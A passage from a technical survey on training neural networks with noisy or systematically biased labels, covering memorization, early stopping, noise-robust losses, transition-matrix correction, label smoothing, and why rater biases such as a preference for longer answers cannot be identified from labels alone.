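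The critic has a point against a cruder version of the worry, that any describable bias in the labels shows up in the model's answers. An error that is less common than the right label mostly doesn't show up, at least when the system gives its most probable answer. But no condition made a wrong label more common than the right one, so the experiment didn't test the cases item 20 is about and can't be evidence against it there.

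### How far a memorized mistake spreads

Fitting every wrong label in the training set harms some networks' predictions on new inputs more than others'. Theorists distinguish three outcomes by how the error on new inputs changes as the amount of training data grows. Overfitting is benign if the error still approaches the lowest achievable level, tempered if it settles between that level and the error from guessing, and catastrophic if it gets as bad as guessing or worse.

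Simple rules based on neighbors show how the outcomes can differ. Suppose there are two classes, a random 20% of the training labels are flipped, and the dataset is so large that the nearest neighbors of almost any new input belong to its true class. A rule that copies the label of the single nearest training example fits the training set perfectly. It errs on a new input whenever that neighbor's label is flipped, so its error rate is 20%. More data doesn't lower that rate, so this is tempered overfitting.

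A vote among the three nearest neighbors errs only if at least two of them have flipped labels. The chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. With eleven neighbors it is about 1.2%. These votes also overrule many of the flipped labels in the training set, so they do not fit it perfectly. But one can build a rule that does, by returning the recorded label for any input identical to a training example and taking a vote everywhere else. If the number of voters grows along with the data, but more slowly, this rule memorizes every mistake and its error on new inputs still approaches zero. The overfitting is benign because each memorized mistake affects only a single point.

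These results depend on the flipped labels being scattered. If the flipped 20% of labels instead cover one recognizable region of inputs, all the neighbors in that region have wrong labels. Copying one neighbor, taking a vote of eleven, and using the otherwise benign rule then each give wrong answers on about 20% of new inputs.

The overfitting in Zhang and colleagues' mixed-label experiments looks more tempered than benign. The networks fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose with the label noise but stayed below that of random guessing. Results from a single dataset of fixed size can't show what would happen with more data.

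There is also no agreed explanation of why networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new inputs. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine the common answer that training picks the simplest of the many networks that fit. The classical generalization bounds concern the simplicity of a whole family of networks, while this answer relies on properties of the one network that training found, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to generalization, and that calling them "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption. If they are right, an appeal to simplicity can't by itself guarantee that the scattered evaluator mistakes a network has memorized won't affect its outputs on new inputs.

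## Measurements of which labels are learned first, and early stopping

Networks that end up fitting wrong labels usually go through an earlier stage in which they have learned the common pattern but memorized few of the exceptions. Early stopping means ending training at about that stage, before the training loss reaches its minimum. It is the simplest way to keep a network from fitting evaluators' mistakes, but it only works for mistakes that the network is slow to learn.

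### The order in which networks learn

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. The networks' accuracy on held-out examples peaked before they had fitted much of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

The team also counted the images for which a tiny change to the pixels would change the network's answer. This count rose steeply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to memorizing the random labels, which suggests that memorizing requires a more complicated function. In another test, the team trained 100 perceptrons for one epoch each, from different starting weights. With real data, the perceptrons classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, so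 some examples fit the common patterns much better than others. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly.

Held-out accuracy shows the order of learning only indirectly. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked the mislabeled training examples. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a 34-layer residual network, and recorded whether it classified each mislabeled image as the true class, the wrong class it was labeled with, or something else. Early in training, the network gave many of these images their true class, although it had received only the wrong label for them. Later it switched to the wrong label.

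Training to the end can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Manifold DivideMix* (2023), an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 41.4% accuracy at its best epoch and 18.5% at its last. The training data contained wrong labels on the dataset's own images and images from another collection, each at a rate of 40%. Label noise lowers accuracy even when training stops at the best epoch. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Liu, Razavian and colleagues list best-epoch accuracies of 86.8% with 20% noise, 79.4% with 50%, 62.9% with 80% and 42.7% with 90%.

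### Why the right labels win at first

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain the order by comparing the gradients of individual examples. With two classes, the gradient of the loss on one example is

(f − y) ∇h,

where y is the recorded label, 0 or 1, and f is the probability that the network gives to class 1. The vector ∇h shows how the network's output for this input responds to each weight. Similar inputs have similar ∇h, so two pictures of sevens push the weights in nearly the same direction if they have the same label, and in nearly opposite directions if one of them has the wrong label.

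Before training, f is about 0.5 for every input, so every example pushes about equally hard and the more common label determines the direction of the combined push. If 40 of 100 sevens have the wrong label, they cancel the push from 40 of the 60 with the right label. The remaining push is in the same direction as if all the labels were right, but a fifth as strong. The network therefore learns to recognize sevens, and its loss on the 40 wrong labels rises.

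This advantage shrinks as the network learns, because the factor f − y gets smaller for right labels and larger for wrong ones. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 55%. The right labels then push with a total strength of 60 × 0.45 = 27, and the wrong ones with 40 × 0.55 = 22. At 60%, both totals are 24, so the common push is zero. The ideal predictor of recorded labels would also give the right class 60%, since 60% of the recorded labels are right. From then on, the network can lower its training loss only by memorizing which sevens are mislabeled.

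The experiment's results were close to this simplified calculation. When Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a network to tell sevens from nines with 40% of the labels wrong, the ratio of the right labels' push to the wrong labels' push started at about 1.5 and fell to about 1 by the best stopping point. With more classes, the right labels start with a bigger advantage because the wrong labels are spread over several classes, so the starting ratio for ten classes and 40% noise is about 13.5.

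Their proof assumes that ∇h hardly changes during training, which holds for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. In their model, each input combines a signal that depends on its true class with a patch of random noise unique to that input. They analyze a two-layer convolutional network trained with fewer than half of the labels flipped at random.

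In the first stage, the network learns the signal faster than the noise patches. By the end of this stage, it assigns every training example its true class, even the mislabeled ones. In the second stage, the loss on the correctly labeled examples is already small, so the mislabeled ones dominate training. The network starts to learn their noise patches and uses them to reproduce the wrong labels. Its error on new inputs then stays above a fixed level, although the test inputs in this proof reuse noise patches from the training set, which makes memorization more harmful than it might otherwise be. Han, Huang and colleagues note that their analysis covers only random label noise, not errors whose probability depends on the input.

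Linear classifiers, like deep networks, can learn the true classes first and memorize the wrong labels later. Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that this happens when the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are training examples.

### A theorem about early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a point where the network predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

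They assume that the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true class. Each class corresponds to a number between −1 and 1, and any two of these numbers are at least δ apart. In every cluster, at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels are wrong. The network has one hidden layer, random starting weights and enough hidden units to tell the clusters apart, and it trains on squared error. Then, with high probability, training can be stopped at a point where the network's output for any input in any cluster is closest to the number for its true class. The number of steps needed grows at most about as fast as K, and doesn't depend on the number of examples.

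With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With ten classes, δ is at most 2/9 and the limit falls to 2.8%, far below what networks tolerate in experiments. The wrong labels don't have to be random. An adversary could choose them, as long as no cluster gets too many. Many systematic errors violate this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For example, if annotators label every frog on asphalt as a truck, and these pictures form a cluster, all of that cluster's labels are wrong.

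The theorem works because inputs in the same cluster are nearly identical, so a change in the weights moves the network's outputs for all of them together. It is easy to shift a cluster's common output and hard to give two neighbors different outputs. Li and colleagues express this through the Jacobian J, a table with one row per training example that lists how the output for that example responds to each weight. As long as the weights stay near their starting values, a step of size η turns the vector of remaining errors r into approximately

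r − η J Jᵀ r.

Any part of the error that lies along a direction with singular value s therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηs² at each step. The Jacobian has a few large singular values, which correspond to the common outputs of the clusters, and many small ones. The true labels lie in the directions with large values, and the scatter caused by wrong labels lies mostly in the others. Suppose ηs² is 0.5 for a large value and 0.005 for a small one. After ten steps, the network has removed 99.9% of the error along the large-value direction but only 5% along the small-value one. After 1,000 steps it has removed over 99% of both, so it has memorized the wrong labels.

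Li and colleagues also found this structure in a real network. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 singular values were more than a tenth of the largest. The assumption about clusters is harder to defend. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that it requires several correctly labeled examples very close to each mislabeled one, and that real datasets often lack them.

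### Choosing when to stop

The standard procedure for early stopping uses a validation set, a set of examples held out from training. After every epoch, engineers measure the network's accuracy on this set and save the network if its accuracy is the highest so far. If accuracy hasn't improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, they stop training and go back to the saved version. Ideally the validation labels are correct, but careful labeling is expensive.

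Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested whether validation labels with the same noise as the training labels would do. For wrong labels that are spread evenly over c classes at a rate η, they give the formula

noisy error = η + [1 − cη/(c − 1)] × clean error.

With ten classes and 36% wrong labels, a network with 5% error against the correct labels has 39% error against the noisy ones, and a network with 20% error against the correct labels has 48%. The noisy labels still rank the two networks correctly, and early stopping requires only the ranking.

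For every other kind of noise, Toner and Storkey proved that the order can be wrong in some cases. They found an example with decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier, on a dataset where 42% of the labels were wrong and the errors favored particular classes. The tree depth with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. Neural networks did much better on the same data, and their clean and noisy accuracy peaked almost together. The table shows more results for neural networks trained with cross-entropy, all measured on clean test labels.

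| Dataset | Noise | Stopped using clean labels | Stopped using noisy labels | Not stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | evenly spread | 88.3% | 88.4% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | evenly spread | 83.0% | 83.2% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | favors some classes | 73.3% | 73.3% | 70.6% |
| MNIST | varies between inputs | 97.5% | 97.4% | 92.8% |

Across ten noisy datasets and six losses, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training worked as well as using clean ones in 93% of settings, within the uncertainty. Stopping early with noisy labels beat training to the end in 75% of settings. In some of the others it gave worse results, perhaps because the rule stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, when the lull was only temporary.

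All of this depends on the right label remaining the most common one for each kind of input. Toner and Storkey found that the two ways of stopping diverged as soon as the noise rate passed the point where this was no longer true, which was 33% for uneven noise on MNIST and 90% for even noise on Fashion-MNIST. As with a mislabeled test set, learning the training set's systematic error improves the network's score on a validation set that shares the error, so the score gives no signal to stop.

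Other methods need no validation set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces Label Wave, which counts how many training examples' predicted labels change from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns the common patterns. It rises again when the network begins to fit wrong labels, because this also disturbs its predictions for correctly labeled examples. Label Wave averages the count over a few epochs and stops training when that average reaches its first low point.

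Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure how readily a network memorizes. In one demonstration, they repeatedly trained two networks on the same picture of a deer labeled "cat". A network previously trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while one previously trained with 50% label noise took two. For their practical measure, they give a small batch of images random labels, take one trial training step on it, and record how much the loss falls. Across networks trained with 50% label noise, this measure correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that the network had fitted.

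Both methods detect the instability or the ease of memorizing that comes with fitting scattered errors, so they should not be expected to detect a systematic error.

The experiments behind these methods used image classifiers trained for many epochs. Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few epochs, so there is probably little memorization for these methods to detect. Stopping even earlier mostly means using less of the data. A validation set can still show when the model is getting worse.

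### Holding a network at the early stage

Early stopping has a cost even when the timing is good, because the network also stops learning from the right labels. Early-learning regularization, the method that Liu, Razavian and colleagues propose, lets training continue but adds a penalty for abandoning earlier answers. For each training example, it keeps a running average t of the probabilities that the network has given to the classes so far. The loss for that example becomes

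cross-entropy + λ log(1 − Σ p(k) t(k)),

where p(k) is the network's current probability for class k, the sum runs over the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is lowest when the current answer agrees with the average.

Suppose the recorded label of a frog picture is "truck", but early in training the network gave "frog" 90% and "truck" 10%. If it now swapped these probabilities, the cross-entropy would fall by about 2.20 and the added term would rise by about 1.52λ. With λ above roughly 1.45, the swap would increase the total loss, so training favors the early answer. The added term also stops the gradients of correctly labeled examples from fading, so these examples continue to influence the weights.

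On CIFAR-10 with 40% evenly spread noise, the method reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. With 80% noise, it reached 73.9%, compared with 53.8%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong.

The method relies on the network's early answers being more accurate than the recorded labels. If the network learned a systematic error early, the penalty would make that error harder to correct, even when an occasional correct label contradicted it.

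### When wrong labels are as easy to learn as right ones

Early stopping and early-learning regularization both require the network to learn wrong labels more slowly than right ones. The experiments with random errors almost guaranteed this, because each wrong label pushed the weights in a direction that few other examples did. But when errors are predictable, the examples that share an error have similar inputs and the same wrong label, so their gradients agree just as those of correctly labeled examples do.

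A toy network that receives 1,000 pictures of frogs illustrates the difference. A positive output means "frog" and a negative one means "truck". The output for each picture is the sum of two weights, one used for all the pictures and one used only for that picture. All weights start at zero. The recorded labels are +1 for frog and −1 for truck, and each training step changes every weight by 0.0005 times the sum of the remaining errors on the pictures that use it.

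Suppose first that 100 of the 1,000 pictures, chosen at random, are mislabeled "truck". The first step raises the shared weight by 0.0005 × (900 − 100) = 0.4, while the individual weight of each mislabeled picture falls by only 0.0005. The shared weight soon settles near 0.8, and the individual weights of the mislabeled pictures need about 1,175 steps to outweigh it. If training stops before then, the network classifies all 1,000 pictures correctly.

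Now suppose the frogs are all sitting on asphalt, and annotators have labeled 900 of them as trucks. The arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed. After one step the network classifies every picture as a truck, and it is wrong about most of them whenever training stops. It memorizes the 100 correct labels after about 1,175 steps, so stopping early makes it slightly less accurate.

Many systematic errors fall between these two cases because they are exceptions to a wider rule that the network also learns. Suppose 950 pictures of ordinary frogs are labeled correctly, while 50 pictures of frogs on asphalt are all labeled "truck" and share a second weight. The network at first labels all 1,000 pictures "frog", because the ordinary frogs dominate the weight that all the pictures share. After a little under 30 steps, the second weight changes the network's label for the frogs on asphalt to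 "truck". The network learns this exception more slowly than the main rule but about 40 times as fast as it memorizes isolated mistakes.

A good stopping point therefore exists in this case, but it would be hard to find. On a validation set labeled by the same annotators, accuracy would rise from 95% to 100% as the network learned the error, which would seem a reason to keep training. Even with better information, stopping that early can discard rare but correct labels, because it tends to keep only what many examples support. If the 50 pictures really did show trucks that looked like frogs, the numbers would be exactly the same, and the network would miss a true exception.

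How well early stopping works on human mistakes depends on how much those mistakes resemble randomly flipped labels, which researchers have to measure on labels that people produced. The same concern applies to labels from a weaker model, since its errors are often systematic too.

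## Theorems behind label smoothing and noise-robust losses

Instead of stopping training early, engineers can change the loss so that a network that minimizes it gives the right answers despite the wrong labels. Theorems guarantee this for several losses, each under an assumption about the kind of errors evaluators make.

### Losses whose values add up to a constant

The simplest guarantee comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network outputs. Suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong and that these errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. A network with an average loss of R on the correct labels then has an average loss on the recorded labels of

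(1 − η) R + [η/(K − 1)] (C − R) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] R.

The C − R appears because the losses on all the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one. On the right-hand side, the first term is the same for every network, and the bracket is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. The noise therefore doesn't change which of two networks has the lower loss, so the network with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. The threshold, 90% wrong labels for ten classes, is the same as in the theorem by Priebe and colleagues, but this result doesn't need a network flexible enough to match the frequencies of the recorded labels.

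Absolute error is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and a target of 100% for the recorded label and 0% for the rest. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of p, the loss is 2 − 2p, so the losses for all K possible labels always sum to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. With ten classes, its sum is 23.0 if the network gives each class 10%, and 61.2 if it gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly. Label errors spread evenly over the classes therefore add a penalty for confidence when the network is trained with cross-entropy.

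The expected absolute error for one input is 2 − 2 Σ P(k) p(k), where P(k) is the frequency of recorded label k and p(k) is the probability the network assigns to it. The error is therefore lowest when the network puts 100% on the label evaluators record most often. When 73% of the labels are right and the rest are evenly spread, the ideal predictor gives the right class 73% under cross-entropy and 100% under absolute error. But when evaluators give the same wrong label 95% of the time, the ideal predictor under absolute error gives that wrong label 100%.

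Ghosh and colleagues also proved two results for less regular errors, on the condition that some network could reach zero loss on clean labels. The first covers class-conditional noise and requires the right label to be more common than any single wrong one in every class. The second allows the error rate to vary from input to input, provided all wrong labels are equally likely and the rate stays below (K − 1)/K everywhere. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the second result also covers systematic errors, but only if evaluators are right more often than wrong on every input.

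In their experiments, absolute error did much better than cross-entropy on noisy labels. With 60% of the MNIST labels wrong, test accuracy was 98.0% with absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 53.3% with absolute error and 30.8% with cross-entropy.

### Generalized cross-entropy

A theorem about a loss's minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-100 labels using absolute error as the loss. Its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%, whereas a network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

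The difference comes from how strongly each loss pushes on examples that the network gets wrong. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of p, the recorded label's probability, by 1/p. If the network gives a recorded label 1%, the factor is 100. Absolute error uses the same factor for every example, which keeps the network from concentrating on wrong labels but also from concentrating on right labels that are hard to learn. Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise is the loss

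(1 − p^q)/q,

with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is absolute error up to a constant factor. They mostly used q = 0.7, which multiplies the gradient by about 4 when p is 1%. With ten classes, the sum over all labels then stays between 11.4 and 12.9, so the loss is nearly symmetric.

On a finite dataset, memorizing every recorded label minimizes both this loss and absolute error, just as it minimizes cross-entropy. In practice, the smaller gradients on poorly fitted labels delay memorization, and Zhang and Sabuncu saw no overfitting with q = 0.7 at noise rates up to 50%.

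Dividing a positive loss by its sum over all the labels also makes it symmetric, and designers often add some ordinary cross-entropy when a model learns too slowly with the resulting loss, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) recounts. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a more general method, but its guarantee again assumes evenly spread errors.

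### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the designers know how often evaluators mistake each class for each of the others, they can correct the training loss for those errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives such corrections for two classes, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends them to many classes and to neural networks.

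The error rates go into a transition matrix T, which has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that evaluators record label j for an input of class i. If they label 10% of sevens as ones and the rest correctly, the row for seven contains 0.9 under "seven", 0.1 under "one" and zeros elsewhere. Using one matrix for the whole dataset assumes that the noise is class-conditional.

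Backward correction multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. With two classes and 20% of the labels flipped in each, the corrected loss is

[0.8 × (loss on the recorded label) − 0.2 × (loss on the other label)] / 0.6.

Let A be the network's loss on the right label and B its loss on the wrong one. The recorded label is right 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is

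[0.8 (0.8A − 0.2B) + 0.2 (0.8B − 0.2A)] / 0.6 = A.

The terms with B cancel, which leaves the loss the network would have had on clean labels. For example, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has A = 0.11 and B = 2.30. Its corrected loss is −0.63 when the recorded label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong, and the weighted average is 0.11.

The negative values are a problem on a finite dataset. As the network's probability for a recorded label approaches 100%, the loss on the other label grows without limit, so the corrected loss falls without limit. Memorizing a label therefore lowers the training loss more than it would without the correction.

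Forward correction changes the network's output instead. During training, T converts the network's probabilities for true classes into probabilities for recorded labels, and cross-entropy compares the result with the recorded label. In the 20% example, the loss is −log(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the recorded class. Evaluators record the right label 80% of the time, and the transformed output matches this frequency when the network gives the right class a probability of 100%. Patrini and colleagues proved that the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimizer as the ordinary loss on clean ones, for any T that has an inverse.

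But Zhang and Sabuncu point out that forward correction doesn't protect a network that can memorize the training set, because the loss on each example is still lowest at p = 1. In this example, a network that memorizes every label has a training loss of 0.22. One that learns only the truth can't average below about 0.50, because it can't predict which labels evaluators flipped. *Label Noise* (2023) therefore proposes to keep the training loss from falling below the lowest average a network can reach without memorizing the flipped labels.

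Corrections matter most when error rates differ between classes, as in the earlier example, where evaluators mislabel 10% of class 0 and 30% of class 1. An input with probability r of belonging to class 1 gets the label 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.6r. When r is 50%, this is only 40%, so a network with the usual 50% cutoff picks class 0 too often. Someone who knows the two error rates can lower the cutoff to 40% and, with enough data, remove the extra error.

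### Estimating the matrix

Designers rarely know T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy labels alone. They assume that each class has some "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to it. They train a network on the noisy labels without correction, then find, for each class, an input that the network assigns to that class with very high probability. The network's probabilities for that input become the class's row of T. The method also requires this network to estimate the frequencies of the noisy labels accurately.

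Zhang and Sabuncu compared the corrections with other losses. The table lists their test accuracies at a noise rate of 40%, taken at the epoch that did best on a noisy validation set. In the class-conditional case for CIFAR-10, the errors affected five of the ten classes.

| Dataset and errors | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalized cross-entropy | Forward correction, known matrix | Forward correction, estimated matrix |
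|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, evenly spread | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 54.7% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, class-conditional | 42.7% | 8.2% | 47.2% | 70.8% | 34.4% |

Generalized cross-entropy did best when errors were evenly spread, and correction with the known matrix did best when errors favored some classes. With an estimated matrix, the correction lost much of its advantage, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which makes the estimates poor.

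Forward correction with a known matrix can work even when most of the examples in a class are mislabeled. In one MNIST experiment, Patrini and colleagues labeled 60% of the twos "seven", 60% of the threes "eight" and 60% of the sevens "one", and they swapped 60% of the labels between fives and sixes. Cross-entropy reached 53.0% accuracy, while forward correction reached 97.3% with the true matrix but only 64.9% with the estimated one.

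The estimate goes wrong for the fives and sixes because a true six gets the label "five" 60% of the time, while a true five gets it only 40% of the time. The inputs with the highest probability of the label "five" are therefore sixes, and the procedure uses them as its perfect examples of fives. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) excludes such cases by assuming that each label is more probable for its own class than for any other. Current estimates from noisy labels thus still depend on evaluators being right often enough.

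Clean labels improve the estimate of T, but the correction may help little if the errors depend on more than the true class. Patrini and colleagues computed T for Clothing1M, a dataset of shopping photographs, from 50,000 images with both clean and noisy labels, and forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the recorded label with a mixture. For K classes and a smoothing rate r, the target is

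(1 − r) × (recorded label) + r/K for every class.

With three classes and r = 0.3, label smoothing gives the recorded label a target of 80% and the other two 10% each. Engineers first used it to keep networks from becoming overconfident on ordinary data.

It isn't obvious that smoothing should help with wrong labels, because on average it has the same effect as replacing a share r of the labels at random. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) showed that backward correction for evenly spread errors also combines the recorded label with a uniform spread, but subtracts the spread instead of adding it. In the example with 20% flips, backward correction amounts to training towards targets of 1.33 for the recorded label and −0.33 for the other, while smoothing with r = 0.4 would use 0.8 and 0.2.

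Smoothing, like random replacement of labels, leaves the most common recorded label with the highest probability, so any benefit must come from how it affects training with limited data.

Lukasik and colleagues did find a benefit from label smoothing. They randomized 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels and checked how the network classified the mislabeled training images. Without smoothing, it gave 39.9% of these images their true class and 17.9% their wrong recorded label. With a smoothing rate of 0.2, the figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. On ImageNet, smoothing raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, while forward correction reached 73.4% with its best setting. For linear models, they proved that the term smoothing adds to the loss pulls the weights towards zero, much as weight decay does. They offer this as a partial explanation of why smoothing helps deep networks.

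Smoothing can hurt at high noise rates. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) also tried negative values of r, which move the targets in the same direction as backward correction. They proved that if r = 0 is best with clean labels, the best r for two classes with a flip rate of e is −2e/(1 − 2e). At 20% flips this is −0.67, which gives the same targets as backward correction, 1.33 and −0.33.

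On CIFAR-10 with 60% evenly spread errors, accuracy was 75.3% without smoothing, 73.2% with a smoothing rate of r = 0.8 and 77.4% with r = −6. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that heavy noise has already flattened the label frequencies, and smoothing flattens them further. With 20% errors, r = 0.8 and r = −6 both reached 88.9%, compared with 85.1% without smoothing. The noise rate alone doesn't determine whether positive smoothing helps, since on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, r = 0.4 still raised accuracy from 38.1% to 41.6%. Training with negative rates often got stuck, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a network already trained in the ordinary way, and reported the better of the two results.

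Label smoothing may be safer than loss correction for rare inputs. If an input appears only once and its label is wrong, no other labels can offset the mistake. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that memorizing such a label does more damage under loss correction than under smoothing, because the correction increases confidence in whatever evaluators recorded.

### An evaluator that prefers the longer answer

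Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and favor the longer one. In 75% of the pairs the longer answer really is better, and raters choose it 95% of the time. In the other 25% the shorter answer is better, but raters still choose the longer one 65% of the time. Their overall error rate is

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.20.

If the answers appear in random order, the error rate is 20% whether the first or the second answer is better. A designer who checked a random sample of these labels would therefore get the matrix from the 20% example. That matrix would be correct on average but wrong for both kinds of pair, whose real error rates are 5% and 65%.

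Now apply the corrected loss to the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Let A be the loss for the shorter answer and B the loss for the longer one. The average corrected loss is

[0.35 (0.8A − 0.2B) + 0.65 (0.8B − 0.2A)] / 0.6 = 0.25A + 0.75B.

This is lowest when the network gives the longer answer a probability of 75%. Without the correction it would give that answer 65%, so the correction makes the network more confident in the raters' mistake. The table shows what an ideal predictor that can tell the two kinds of pair apart would output under each method.

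| Method | Probability given to the longer answer when it is better | Probability given to the longer answer when it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95% | 65% |
| Label smoothing, r = 0.2 | 86% | 62% |
| Forward or backward correction for 20% flips | 100% | 75% |
| Absolute error | 100% | 100% |

The correct entry in the last column would be 0%. Under every method, the rule "choose the longer answer" minimizes the loss. That rule is right on 75% of the pairs, while the raters were right on 80%. This bias violates the theorems' assumptions, so the result doesn't show that the theorems are wrong.

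A designer who suspected a length bias could do better by redefining the classes as "the longer answer is better" and "the shorter answer is better". The errors would then be class-conditional, with rates of 5% and 65%, and forward correction with these rates would give the right answer on every pair. But the designer would need to know which feature the errors depend on, and how strongly. Real raters' errors may also depend on tone, topic and many other features.

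### Why the labels alone can't reveal a systematic error

Labels alone cannot show which features mislead the raters, however many are collected. Suppose that in some set of pairs, raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time. The shorter answer could always be better, with raters wrong 65% of the time, or the longer answer could always be better, with raters wrong 35% of the time. The recorded labels have the same probabilities in both cases, so collecting more of them would only measure the 65% more precisely. A training procedure that has nothing else to go on must treat the two cases alike, so it gives the wrong answer in one of them.

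A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. The recorded labels show only the combined effect of the true class probabilities and the transition matrix, and many combinations of the two have the same effect. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that the matrix for an input is in general non-identifiable without further assumptions.

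Assuming one matrix for all inputs helps identify the error rates, but isn't always enough. If the frequency of one label ranges from 20% to 80% across inputs, it could be that the true classes are clear-cut and evaluators flip 20% of the labels, or that evaluators make no mistakes and many inputs are ambiguous. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) chooses the solution with the most clear-cut true classes. In the length example with the redefined classes, this would recover the right rates. It would give the wrong rates if the raters were accurate and disagreed only because some pairs were hard to judge.

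The argument applies only to the information in the labels. A sample of correct labels, or relevant knowledge a model gained from other data, could distinguish the two cases.

### What methods for input-dependent noise require

Input-dependent noise needs a separate matrix T(x) for every input x, and every method for estimating these matrices has to restrict them somehow. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists earlier restrictions, such as limiting the error rates or assuming that errors depend on parts of an image. Its own method also uses the distribution of the inputs to help infer their true classes, which can help if the inputs of each class form a recognizable group.

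*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar inputs have similar transition matrices. This is plausible for many human errors, and it lets the method pool information from neighboring inputs. But if neighboring inputs share a bias, their matrices can be similar under both the right and the wrong explanation of their labels.

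*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) uses the noisy data to infer the most probable true label for some inputs, then trains a second network to predict how evaluators change those labels. This works only if the inferred labels are right. In the length example, inferring them from the majority of recorded labels would count the raters' mistakes as correct.

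A causal approach divides each input into a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to the labeling errors. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that the transition matrix is identifiable if the second part can be recovered. When raters have a length bias, recovering that part means finding out that length misleads them, which is much of the original problem.

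Collecting several labels per input is another option. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative noisy labels for an input are necessary and sufficient to identify its matrix. Repeated labels show how consistent evaluators are, but swapping the names of the true classes, along with the corresponding rows of the matrix, leaves the probabilities of all the recorded labels unchanged. One therefore still has to assume that evaluators are usually right, and three raters with the same length bias may all choose the same worse answer.

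### Losses for noisy preferences

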